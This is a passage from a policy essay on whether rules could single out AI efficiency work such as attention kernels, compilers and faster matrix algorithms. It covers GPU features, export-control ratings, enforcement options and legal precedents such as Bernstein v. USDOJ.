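DLSS is a finished product that a studio adds to its game. Until recently, developers who wanted to run their own networks inside a shader had no common way to reach the matrix units on different makers' cards. DirectX, Microsoft's interface between Windows games and GPUs, now provides one. A preview in 2025 introduced *cooperative vectors*, which let a single thread multiply a matrix by a vector. The feature has since grown into LinAlg Matrix, which became generally available on 2 December 2026, as Coken (2026) announced in *LinAlg Matrix and Shader Model 6.10 are now generally available*. Microsoft's *D3D12 LinAlg Matrix Preview* (2026) describes three ways to use it:

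| Scope | Threads that share a matrix | Main operation | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread | One | Matrix times vector | A small network inside a shader, for example to compute lighting |
| Wave | A wave, which NVIDIA calls a warp | Product of small matrices | Image processing and machine learning |
| Thread group | A whole block | Product of large matrices | "LLM-like networks" |

In the first case, each pixel runs its own small network. A network with four layers of 16 by 16 weights takes 4 × 2 × 16² = 2,048 operations per pixel, or 17 billion for a 4K frame. One use is texture compression, where the network reconstructs the colours from compressed textures as the shader needs them.

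Upscaling and denoising suit the other two scopes better, because they use larger networks and data that many threads share. Microsoft's sample shader for the wave scope is GEMM written in a shading language, with 16-by-16 tiles. For the thread-group scope, the graphics driver chooses the tiles, so a developer can write a single version that works on every make of card.

Vulkan, an open alternative to DirectX, has similar features. Its cooperative matrices correspond to the wave scope, and an NVIDIA extension adds cooperative vectors. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on home computers, already uses Vulkan's cooperative matrices.

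The same DirectX release also removed the old 32-kilobyte limit on the fast memory that a group of threads can share. Two 128-by-128 tiles of 16-bit values need 64 kilobytes. Microsoft's *Announcing Shader Model 6.10 Preview and AgilitySDK 720 Preview* (2026) gives large matrix calculations and drawing triangles in software as reasons for the change.

AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm all have drivers for the December release. Golberg (2026) points out in *DirectX 12 ouvre le rendu par IA aux GeForce, Radeon et Arc* that whether players notice will depend on studios adopting it.

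### Compilers that came from graphics

Shaders need compilers too, and many graphics compilers use LLVM, including Microsoft's compiler for DirectX shaders and Intel's for its GPUs. Open Shading Language, which film studios use to describe surfaces such as skin and metal, also uses LLVM.

Slang is a newer shading language that two of Brook's developers helped create. A programmer can write a shader once and compile it for DirectX, Vulkan or CUDA. Slang can also differentiate a shader automatically, as JAX does for the land model, so a program can adjust a material until the rendered image matches a photograph.

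Halide, a language for image processing that researchers at MIT introduced in 2012, had more influence on AI. Its programs keep the *algorithm*, which defines each pixel of the result, separate from the *schedule*, which sets the order of the work and where to store the intermediate results. A simple blur shows why this is useful. The algorithm takes two lines:

h(x,y) = [in(x−1,y) + in(x,y) + in(x+1,y)] / 3

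b(x,y) = [h(x,y−1) + h(x,y) + h(x,y+1)] / 3

One schedule computes all of h first, which takes the least arithmetic but sends a whole extra image to memory and back. Another computes h only when b needs it, which saves the memory traffic but computes each value three times. A third works in tiles of 32 by 32 pixels. Each tile needs 34 rows of h, so the program computes about 6% more of h than necessary, but h stays in fast memory. The programmer can try all three without changing the two formulas, so there is no risk of altering the picture.

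The same choice arises at every layer of a neural network. TVM, a 2018 compiler for neural networks, adopted Halide's separation of algorithm and schedule and reused some of Halide's code. Adobe uses Halide in Photoshop, and Google uses it to process photographs on its phones.

Graphics software also uses compiler techniques from machine learning. Microsoft's *Evolving DirectX for the ML Era on Windows* (2026) describes a compiler that takes a complete neural network, merges its operations and plans its memory use, much as XLA does, and runs it alongside a game's ordinary drawing commands.

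### CUDA Tile and the scanned rabbit

CUDA Tile, NVIDIA's counterpart to Triton, lets programmers write kernels in terms of tiles instead of threads. This suits matrix products but is less convenient for jobs such as following a ray through a scene, where each thread may need to do something different. NVIDIA already had libraries of thread-level code for many of those jobs, but a tile kernel couldn't call them. A program that needed both tile code and these libraries had to use separate kernels and pass intermediate results through the GPU's large, slow memory.

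NVIDIA's *Combine Tile Code and SIMT Library Calls in One Kernel* (3 December 2026) presents a preview feature that removes this obstacle. Each library comes with a file that describes its functions to the compiler. When a tile kernel calls one of these functions, the compiler looks up how many threads it needs and which thread must hold which numbers. The compiler then rearranges the tile to match, sets aside shared memory and combines the tile code and library function into one kernel.

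NVIDIA's example reconstructs a surface from scanned points on the Stanford bunny, a standard test model in computer graphics, and colours it by how uncertain each part is. According to the AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, a single kernel combines tile code for the matrix products with thread code that casts rays, looks up statistical relationships between points and solves triangular systems of equations. The summary gives speedups of 1.5 to 2.8 times, but these compare FP32 with TF32, a shorter number format that runs on Tensor Cores, so they don't measure the time saved by using one kernel instead of several.

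The feature is useful in many kinds of programs. NVIDIA's other example is a three-dimensional Fourier transform spread over up to 64 GPUs, and an AI developer could use it to combine steps of a neural network.

### What graphics keeps to itself

Much graphics hardware has almost no use in AI. Rasterisation circuits work out which pixels a triangle covers, and texture units fetch and blend image data. Ray-tracing units search a tree of nested boxes to find the first object that a ray hits, which avoids testing the ray against every triangle in the scene. NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which it designed mainly for AI and scientific computing, have no ray-tracing units.

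Research on this hardware deals with its own problems. For example, in a forest of moving plants, the program must keep updating the tree of boxes. *How tetrahedral cages significantly reduce BVH memory usage* (Gruen, 2026) presents an AMD technique that reduces the memory and updating the tree needs, and reports tracing 25,000 separately animated plants at more than 60 frames per second. Microsoft has added two other improvements to DirectX, which Bishop describes in *Shader Execution Reordering, Opacity Micromaps added to DirectX*. The first groups rays that need the same shader, so that neighbouring threads do the same work. The second records which parts of a leaf or fence are solid, so that the chip can skip many checks for holes. Governments could leave all this research unrestricted without helping AI developers much.

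### Games, film and design under a restriction

Existing games would keep working under a restriction, and most of the loss would be in neural rendering, such as DLSS 5. NVIDIA's March 2026 demonstration of DLSS 5 needed two RTX 5090 cards, one for the game and one for the network (Thacker, 2026). Six months later it ran on one card, and NVIDIA reports a fivefold improvement. In October NVIDIA announced a model twice as fast again (*DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark*, 2026). A freeze on such work in March would have left DLSS 5 out of reach of nearly all players, although some of the gain came from changes to the network itself. Some people would not have considered this a loss, since many players and artists complained that DLSS 5 altered characters' faces or made them look plastic.

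MIRI's November agreement would probably allow most of this work. A network that lights a basketball player is a specific application, and a kernel that only runs trained networks isn't a training method. The 8-bit training methods behind the DLSS 4 transformer are less likely to be allowed, because a language-model developer might be able to use them too. The earlier treaty is worded more broadly and would restrict more of the work.

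Film studios would lose less at first. NVIDIA notes that a single effects frame can take hours or days to render, so a studio can often make up for a slower kernel with more machines or more time. But film sets that show live computer-generated backgrounds need results as quickly as games do. Designers would keep their ordinary drawing and ray-tracing tools, but a broad rule against general compiler improvements would directly affect work like the bunny reconstruction, which relies on them.

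However, a rule that exempted everything sold as graphics would exempt too much. LinAlg Matrix is part of a graphics interface, but Microsoft designed its thread-group scope with networks like language models in mind. If an engineer at AMD improves the driver's choice of tiles for a game's upscaler, a language model that uses the same feature may well run faster too.

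## Whether a rule could single out AI work

A rule against making AI cheaper to develop would need a test that officials could apply to new software. They could look at the operation the software computes, the precision of its numbers, the chip it runs on, its stated purpose, the organisation that develops it, or its measured effect on the cost of training models. Some of these tests would restrict scientific software and still miss work that is very important to AI developers.

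### Six tests on six pieces of work

Each test needs a definite wording before anyone can apply it. Suppose a rule restricted one of the following:

- *Operation:* work on attention or matrix multiplication.
- *Precision:* work on arithmetic with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.
- *Chip:* software written for GPUs at least as powerful as an H100.
- *Purpose:* work that its developers describe as meant for training general-purpose AI.
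- *Developer:* efficiency work at companies that train frontier models.
- *Effect:* work that makes a standard training run at least 5% cheaper.

The table shows which of six pieces of work each rule would cover. "Tile scheduling" is a general improvement to how Triton orders and overlaps the processing of tiles. The communication library passes data among thousands of chips during training.

| Work | Operation | Precision | Chip | Purpose | Developer | Effect |
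|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Emulated DGEMM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tile scheduling in Triton | No | No | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |
| Sparse direct solver | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Communication library | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Faster matrix algorithm | Yes | No | No | No | Depends | No, so far |

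A government that wanted to slow frontier AI while doing little other harm would want "yes" for the attention kernel and the communication library, and "no" for emulated DGEMM and the sparse solver. Only the effect test gives all four of these answers. Neither answer is right for the Triton improvement, because it would speed up both a seismic stencil and a language model.

The chip test is the crudest. It covers everything except the matrix algorithm, which is mathematics and isn't specific to any chip. Under it, an engineer who tuned a sparse solver for a B200 would need permission, and so would the ABINIT team.

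The operation test covers emulated DGEMM, which chemists need, and misses the communication library. A narrower version could name attention alone, but attention is mostly ordinary matrix multiplication. Ringlein and colleagues give the standard formula:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q, K and V are tables with one row of d numbers for each token, or piece of text. The product QKᵀ scores every pair of tokens, softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and a second matrix product uses those weights to combine the rows of V. With 8,192 tokens there are 67 million scores. FlashAttention and similar kernels avoid writing all the scores to the GPU's large memory by processing them in tiles. For each row, they keep the largest score so far and a running sum, and they rescale earlier results whenever they find a larger score.

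An attention kernel is special because it merges the three steps. A developer who couldn't work on attention kernels could write the steps separately and improve a general compiler until it merged them well. Officials would then have to accept a much less effective rule or extend it to compilers, which would again cover seismologists.

A test of stated purpose would spare most scientists but would depend on how people describe their work. Ringlein and colleagues wrote their kernel to run finished models, so a rule about training would not cover it. But the attention calculation when a model processes a prompt is essentially the same as in the forward half of a training step. Training also needs a kernel for the other half, which calculates how to adjust the weights. The purpose test can also cover science by accident, as with Daviator, the physics library that NVIDIA promotes as a way to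 make AI training data.

Measured effect is the most sensible of the six tests, but it would be awkward to use. The result depends on the model used for the test. If attention takes 20% of the training time, a kernel that doubles its speed cuts the total by 10%. If attention takes 8%, the same kernel saves 4% and would be treated as harmless. Yet seventeen improvements that each cut training time by 4% would together halve it. Nobody can measure a kernel's effect before it is written, so the test suits a rule about publishing or using software better than a rule about research.

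### A faster way to multiply matrices

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, so a much better algorithm for it could matter more than any kernel. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices split into a two-by-two grid of blocks using seven block products instead of eight. Repeating the method within each block product reduces the total to about n^2.81 multiplications. Mathematicians call the lowest achievable power the *exponent* of matrix multiplication. By early 2026 they had proved that it is at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2.

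In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the results. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, and outside researchers have since re-proved that limit. On 24 November the company released a proof that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent. It also wrote a formal proof of the exponent's value in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

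OpenAI's October proof established the limit without spelling out an algorithm. Researchers outside the company soon supplied one, including Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Pass's method obtains c + 2 results about products of polynomials from only c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the trick in many variables produces a rule like Strassen's for much larger grids of blocks. For a given c, it can reach any exponent above

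(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 2 this is 3, no better than the ordinary method. With c = 10 it is about 2.367, below the old record, and with c = 100 it is about 2.261. It approaches 9/4 as c grows.

None of this makes a GPU faster. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that it would be faster only for matrices far too large to exist, because the number of operations is n^(9/4) times an enormous constant. If the constant were a million, the algorithm would be faster than the ordinary method only above 100 million rows. Storing one matrix of that size in 16-bit numbers would take 20 million gigabytes. Maier also concludes that practical computing won't change.

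The November proof doesn't rule out a practical improvement, though. OpenAI's paper shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 8,192 that is about 320 million, while the ordinary method uses 550 billion. There may be a useful algorithm in between. Strassen's method saves an eighth of the multiplications each time a program applies it, but it needs extra additions and memory traffic and is less accurate, so libraries seldom use it.

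A practical algorithm would also weaken a training cap more directly than a faster kernel does, because it would reduce the number of operations that training requires. A developer could then train a larger model within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

The six tests handle this case badly. The operation test would have restricted two months of pure mathematics with no effect on AI. The developer test would have covered OpenAI's proofs but not Pass's algorithm, even though it is the one a programmer could in principle write as code. The effect test would correctly have restricted none of it. If someone later finds a practical version, the effect test will identify that too, but probably after the idea is public.

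### How export rules rate computers

Numerical precision looks like a more objective test than purpose or effect, and American export controls have relied on it for twenty years. In the early 2000s the controls used a rating that counted operations on both short and long numbers. By then even cheap processors had fast multimedia instructions for short numbers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting these short-number operations overstated a machine's performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two.

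The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wanted to control the machines that mattered most for national security, such as those that the Departments of Defense and Energy used for simulation. It decided that double precision was the best measure of them and introduced a rating called Adjusted Peak Performance:

APP = Σ W · R, summed over the computer's processors

R is how many trillion additions and multiplications a processor can do per second on numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The bureau chose the weights to reflect the share of peak speed that each kind of machine reached on real programs.

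The controls on AI chips use a different rating, Total Processing Performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the main entry for these chips, and CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the regulations, showed in August 2026 that exporters still had to state the total rating of their shipments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the same rating to compare chips and gives the formula:

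TPP = 2 · (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) · (bits in each number multiplied)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. An H100 does 494.5 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Because the formula also multiplies by the number of bits, splitting each 16-bit circuit into two 8-bit ones doesn't change the rating. The formula doesn't count the extra speed some chips get by skipping zeros.

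The table shows three chips' ratings under both formulas, based on the vendors' peak rates. GPUs count as non-vector processors, with a weight of 0.3, and each chip's TPP is its highest across number formats.

| Chip | FP64, trillion operations per second | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 37 | 11.1 | 36,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 56,000 |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | 86.4 | 36,800 |

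The B300 has about one-thirtieth of the B200's APP but over 50% more TPP. In 2006 the control level for a whole computer was an APP of 0.75. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised that level, but a single B300, one of the most powerful AI chips on sale, would have been well under even the 2006 limit.

APP also excludes emulation, because it counts only the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic. AMD's engineers used emulation to get 74 trillion double-precision operations per second from a B300-generation GPU, which would be an APP of about 22. GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026) reports that researchers at ETH Zurich used a B300's 4-bit units to compute a large matrix product up to 83 times as fast as the native double-precision routine.

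TPP classifies the B300 correctly, but it doesn't separate AI chips from scientific ones. The MI430X, AMD's chip for scientists, scores slightly higher than a B200. Its double-precision circuits alone would score 288 × 64 = 18,432, more than an H100's total. Covering both kinds of chip may be reasonable for an export control, since the MI430X can also train AI models. But a rule for "software written for chips with a high TPP" would cover most of scientific computing on new GPUs.

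MIRI's drafters write that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips, so their limit on unmonitored clusters applies regardless of what the owner uses the chips for.

### Article VII and numerical precision

Inspectors have to work out what a monitored cluster is doing. Article VII of MIRI's agreement would let them limit the numerical precision of the cluster's chips "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". It would also let them limit the bandwidth between chips, so that the cluster could run finished models but not train new ones.

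A few years ago, these two limits would have separated most AI work from scientific simulation. Training a large model takes fast links between chips and fast low-precision arithmetic. Running a finished model takes the same arithmetic but often works with slower links. Large simulations usually need fast links, but at that time they did their arithmetic in double precision. Inspectors could have limited AI companies to slow links and scientists to double precision, and neither group could then have trained a frontier model efficiently.

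Emulation removes the difference between simulation and training, because a chemist who multiplies large matrices on a B300 now also needs fast links and 8-bit arithmetic. At the speed AMD's engineers measured, 16 such chips would perform 10²² FP8 operations in less than three days. If those operations were for training, the owner would need approval under the agreement. A meter that only counted low-precision operations would not show whether they were for training or simulation.

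The agreement's method of counting operations is a good way to measure a training run, but it doesn't help inspectors identify one. It counts the run's operations either as they are or as the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't shrink the total by changing number formats.

Inspectors could go further and switch off all low-precision arithmetic in clusters that claim to do science. How much this would hinder a secret training run depends on the chip. Suppose somebody wants to perform 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 chips that run at half their peak speed:

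- On B200s, this takes about 5 days in FP8 and 21 months in FP64.
- On B300s, it takes about 5 days in FP8 and 53 years in FP64.
- On MI430Xs, it takes about 80 days in FP64.

(These figures leave out the extra memory that training in FP64 would need, so the real times would be longer.)

The limit would stop training on the B300, but scientists would also lose the emulation they depend on there. On the MI430X, scientists would lose much less, but someone could still reach the agreement's threshold for banned training runs in under three months without any low-precision arithmetic.

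A compromise would allow low-precision arithmetic only inside an approved library that takes double-precision matrices and returns double-precision results. The chemist would keep fast matrix products. At AMD's measured speed, 1,000 B300-generation chips would need about five months to perform 10²⁴ operations through such a library, compared with five days for ordinary FP8. The library would have to enforce a minimum precision, because emulation speeds up as users request fewer digits. Scientists would still be unable to write their own FP8 kernels for stencils or Fourier transforms, the kind of work Matsuoka recommends for chips with little FP64.

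Numerical precision is an even worse test for research than for chips. A better way to feed 8-bit tiles to the matrix units improves both AI training and emulated DGEMM, and the code doesn't show which one the engineer had in mind, though ten years ago an official could have assumed it was AI.

### A rule for frontier developers

Someone who favours targeting could accept all this and answer that a rule doesn't have to classify all the world's code, because few organisations train frontier models. MIRI's drafters counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them from the same companies. A government could require those companies to get approval for efficiency work and exempt everyone else, including materials scientists. Officials would then have to read code from only a few dozen companies.

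A recent American export rule for hardware depends on who receives the computing power, so officials don't need to decide whether a customer's program is AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials must still decide what "significant" means. The rule controls access to chips, which is easier to define than research.

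The rule for developers could also name the two kinds of software that have few uses outside AI. One is attention kernels, at least as long as the rule doesn't also cover the compilers that can produce them.

Communication libraries for training are the other. When thousands of chips train one model, each usually calculates adjustments to the model's weights from its own share of the examples. The library then adds up the adjustments and gives every chip the total, an operation called *all-reduce*. In the common ring method, each chip sends nearly twice the size of the data being added up. If there are 70 billion adjustments of two bytes each, the data takes up 140 gigabytes and each chip sends about 280 gigabytes per step, although developers have ways to reduce this.

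Scientists have used all-reduce since the 1990s through MPI, the standard way for the nodes of a supercomputer to exchange messages. But an iterative solver often needs only the sum of one number from each node, so it is limited by delay rather than by the volume of data. Software tuned to move hundreds of gigabytes among thousands of GPUs would help it little. A large Fourier transform does move a lot of data, but in a different pattern, one that some AI models also use. Scientific and AI uses therefore overlap somewhat, but much less than they do for matrix multiplication. Article VIII already covers part of this work, since it restricts distributed training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities.

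A rule like this looks workable, and I expect it would do scientists little harm. Its weakness is that the companies it covers could keep using useful work published by outsiders. University researchers created FlashAttention, for example, and Ringlein and colleagues wrote their attention kernel at IBM. NVIDIA would be the hardest case because it writes the libraries that both chemists and AI companies use and also trains its own language models. Covering NVIDIA would affect cuBLAS and cuDSS, but exempting it would leave the most important supplier of fast training software unrestricted. OpenAI raises a smaller version of the same problem because it developed Triton, which the seismic stencil and the land model both use.

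The rule would also not cover most of the arithmetic in training. If attention takes a fifth of the training time, stopping all further work on attention kernels would prevent a saving of at most 20%. Much of the remaining time goes to matrix multiplication, which chemists also use.

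## Whether a restriction could be enforced

Inspectors would have a short list of offices to visit if a rule applied only to the few dozen companies that train frontier models, but not if it applied to all work on better kernels and compilers, because that work needs so little equipment. For example, an engineer could test an idea for loading tiles faster in a matrix kernel by running the 8,192-by-8,192 product 100 times at each of 100 settings, which would take about five seconds of running time on one B200. The test would use 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a millionth of the threshold for monitoring a training run under MIRI's agreement.

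### Who would do the enforcing

MIRI's earlier treaty divides enforcement between national and international bodies. Under *Article IX*, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, tells them what the rules cover and penalises violations. The agency would also set up a secure way to report restricted discoveries that people make by accident, which could easily happen to a compiler engineer.

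An international division could also interview researchers, track where they work and where they are, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell from restricted research. The interviews and tracking could extend to people in "adjacent areas" who have never worked on AI. An engineer who writes sparse solvers for GPUs might well count as one of them.

### How much hardware kernel research needs

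Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations, but he had hardware figures for only 23 of the 36. Of those 23, 13 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. The sample included kernel work. The table converts his hardware figures for efficiency methods into H100s.

| Innovation | Hardware, in H100s | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization (2014) | 0.005 | Negligible |
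| Memory-efficient attention (2021) | 0.12 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| LLM.int8() (2022) | 1.3 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 2.6 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| FP8-LM (2023) | 16 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Sequence parallelism and selective recomputation (2022) | 353 | Negligible |

Developers can check a kernel that computes the same result as before by comparing its outputs with the old ones, without training a model. A new number format changes the results slightly, so its developers have to train models with it to show that the models still learn. For this reason, testing FP8-LM, a method for training in 8-bit arithmetic, took far more computing power than testing the attention kernel FlashAttention.

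*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are enough for every method in the table except the last.

Research on spreading a training run over many chips is easier to detect. Of the nine such methods Barnett lists, seven used more than 16 H100s, though two of those only just did, and the largest used about 480. Communication software for training, which has few uses outside AI, is therefore also one of the easier targets for inspectors.

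One obstacle for kernel writers is that a fast kernel often depends on features of a particular chip, as FlashAttention-3 does. An engineer with a gaming card therefore can't measure how a kernel would run on a data-centre chip like the B200. If governments had moved most data-centre chips into monitored facilities, the engineer would have to rent time there or find someone with a small private cluster.

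### What inspectors could see

Scher sorts 28 possible mechanisms into four groups. Eight help find or prevent secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five check what chips are doing, and three limit the spread of knowledge and AI models. Most of them work much better on a company than on an engineer at home.

In *AI-assisted code review*, an AI system would read all the code at a high-risk organisation and report only violations. This suits kernels better than most research because a kernel's speed is easy to measure. The system could run each change to a company's matrix routines and flag any large speedup, but it couldn't tell whether the speedup was meant for chemists or for AI. Scher points out that inspectors would need proof that every change went through the review and that nobody had tricked the AI doing it. Code on an engineer's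 own computer would never reach the system.

Review before publication would catch more, because many kernel developers work in the open. *Tawa* contributed its compiler to Triton through a public request, which an inspector could also read. But Scher's version of this review applies only to high-risk organisations and researchers, so an unknown engineer could post code before any review, and other people might copy it before anyone took it down.

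Scher also suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, but concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. In 2014, a reviewer reading the plan for Singe would have seen a project about combustion.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is a good precedent for on-site auditors. An auditor at NVIDIA or OpenAI could follow the kernel teams closely. But too many university groups write GPU code for each to have an auditor, and people who work alone have no office where one could be stationed.

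Software on monitored chips probably couldn't identify restricted kernel experiments from signs such as power use and memory traffic. A few seconds of matrix multiplication look much the same whether the user is testing an AI kernel or simulating a molecule. Trying a hundred settings wouldn't be suspicious either, since Triton's automatic search does that in ordinary use.

For secret projects, Scher puts most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Any member of a secret team of thirty could become an informant, while our engineer, who works alone, has nobody to inform on them at first. But the kernel is of little use to an AI project until someone who trains models has it, and each person who receives it could report it.

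Monitoring AI services is probably the measure most likely to reach the engineer at home. Stapleton used AI agents to replace part of CUDA, and Intel's researchers have a language model that rewrites Triton kernels. Scher proposes checking the requests to AI models on monitored chips and the answers they return. An AI company could then refuse to help write a faster training kernel, if it could tell that kernel from a chemist's. The engineer could avoid the check by running a downloadable model on private hardware.

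Inspectors are more likely to stop people from using a new kernel than from writing one. Scher recommends that they check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. For kernels, they could also require an approved copy of each library and compare the cluster's speed with the library's normal speed. An illicit kernel would then be useless for the largest training runs. It would still help someone with a hidden cluster, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for verification.

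### How export law treats published code

American export law does not currently restrict most open research. The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. They can also apply within the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague there counts as an export to that colleague's home country.

However, unclassified software and knowledge fall outside the regulations once they are "published", which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as available to the public without limits on passing them on. Posting code on a public website or presenting it at an open conference counts. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that most open-source software is exempt for this reason. Putting ordinary compiler code such as *Tawa*'s in a public repository therefore doesn't require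 an export licence, whoever downloads it.

NVIDIA's closed libraries probably don't qualify, even though anyone can download them for free, because the licence restricts redistribution. American officials therefore have more power over exports of cuBLAS than over exports of Triton.

A second exemption covers *fundamental research*, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and haven't agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. MIT's *Export Compliance Management Plan* (2025) says the university's policy is to accept only such research. If a sponsor insists on restrictions, MIT will decline the project, stop it or suggest moving it off campus.

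Mandatory review before publication would conflict with that policy. A compiler group that agreed to government review could lose the exemption, and under MIT's rules it would need the provost's approval to continue on campus. Courses taken for a degree have their own exemption, but MIRI's agreement would forbid teaching prohibited research.

Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow these exemptions. Since 2020 the regulations have covered certain files for making guns, even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A similar clause for kernels might stop Americans from posting them, but export law wouldn't stop anyone from writing a kernel and using it at home.

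### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States once tried to control published source code. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence for the program, its instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995.

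Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest where the government had drawn its line. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short value that is very hard to reverse. He thought the distinction absurd because he could build encryption from almost any such function, as Snuffle did. The code he sent to the State Department left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until the user added one. A rule that restricted attention kernels but not general compilers would have a similar gap.

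The rules also exempted printed source code, but the same code on a disk needed a licence. In 1997 supporters of PGP, another encryption program, took its source code out of the country as books and scanned them in Europe.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the American constitution's guarantee of free speech applies. It objected to the licensing system for three main reasons:

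- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test.
- Decisions had a limit of 90 days, but the limit disappeared if officials referred the case to the president.
- An applicant who lost couldn't appeal to a court.

A law requiring compiler researchers to submit their papers for review would face the same objections unless it set a clear test, a short deadline and a right of appeal. A test such as "contributes to frontier AI" might not be clear enough. The court recognised an exception for publications that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, but a government would struggle to meet that standard because the harm from a 10% faster matrix routine would be small and gradual.

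The ruling is famous but weak as a precedent. The judges stressed that it was narrow, and they expressed no opinion on compiled code. In September 1999 the full court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999), but the rehearing never took place.

In January 2000 the government instead loosened the rules, adding what Bernstein's site, cr.yp.to, calls a "big new exception" for publication. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a government lawyer later told the court that officials would not enforce several of the remaining rules, and the case ended without a final decision on them. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code.

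The case was also only about publication. Nobody tried to stop Bernstein from studying encryption in private, so the case doesn't settle whether the United States could forbid the research itself. It doesn't bind other governments either. Today most developers of open encryption software have no duties under these rules. According to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, those who use unusual methods may have to email the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency a link to the software.

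### The intrusion-software rule of 2013

Scher's closest precedent for an international control on a type of software is a rule about hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added an entry on *intrusion software*, which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change what programs do. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the entry covered the systems that deliver and direct such software, as well as the technical knowledge needed to develop the software.

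The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed rules to apply the entry in the United States. Wiggin's *United States to renegotiate controls on intrusion software* explains that, under the part about knowledge, an American would usually have needed a licence to share such knowledge with a foreigner. Security researchers objected to this part because they use the same techniques as attackers when they demonstrate a flaw and help to fix it.

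The exemption for published work didn't solve the problem. In their *BIS public comment* (2015), researchers explained that people often report a flaw only to the company that can fix it, and the exemption wouldn't cover those unpublished reports. Kernel engineers often work in private too, for example when they tune a routine for one laboratory's machine.

Over a hundred members of Congress asked the White House to intervene, and the United States renegotiated with the other countries. In December 2017 the countries exempted knowledge shared to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. The United States published its own version of the rule in 2021, with an exception that lets exporters send the controlled items to most countries without a licence. KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reports that the U.S. rule became final in May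 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Governments can therefore agree on a software control and correct a badly worded one, though in this case it took years. A similar correction may be harder to make for kernels, because a report about a security flaw usually has an obvious recipient, the company or team that can fix it, while a faster matrix routine is useful to anyone who multiplies matrices. The episode also provides little evidence about whether the rule stopped any attackers, and the rule covered exports rather than banning research.

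### NVIDIA as the point of control

If governments can't watch every engineer, they could try to enforce a restriction through NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips. NVIDIA already uses its hardware, licences and drivers to limit what customers can do with its products.

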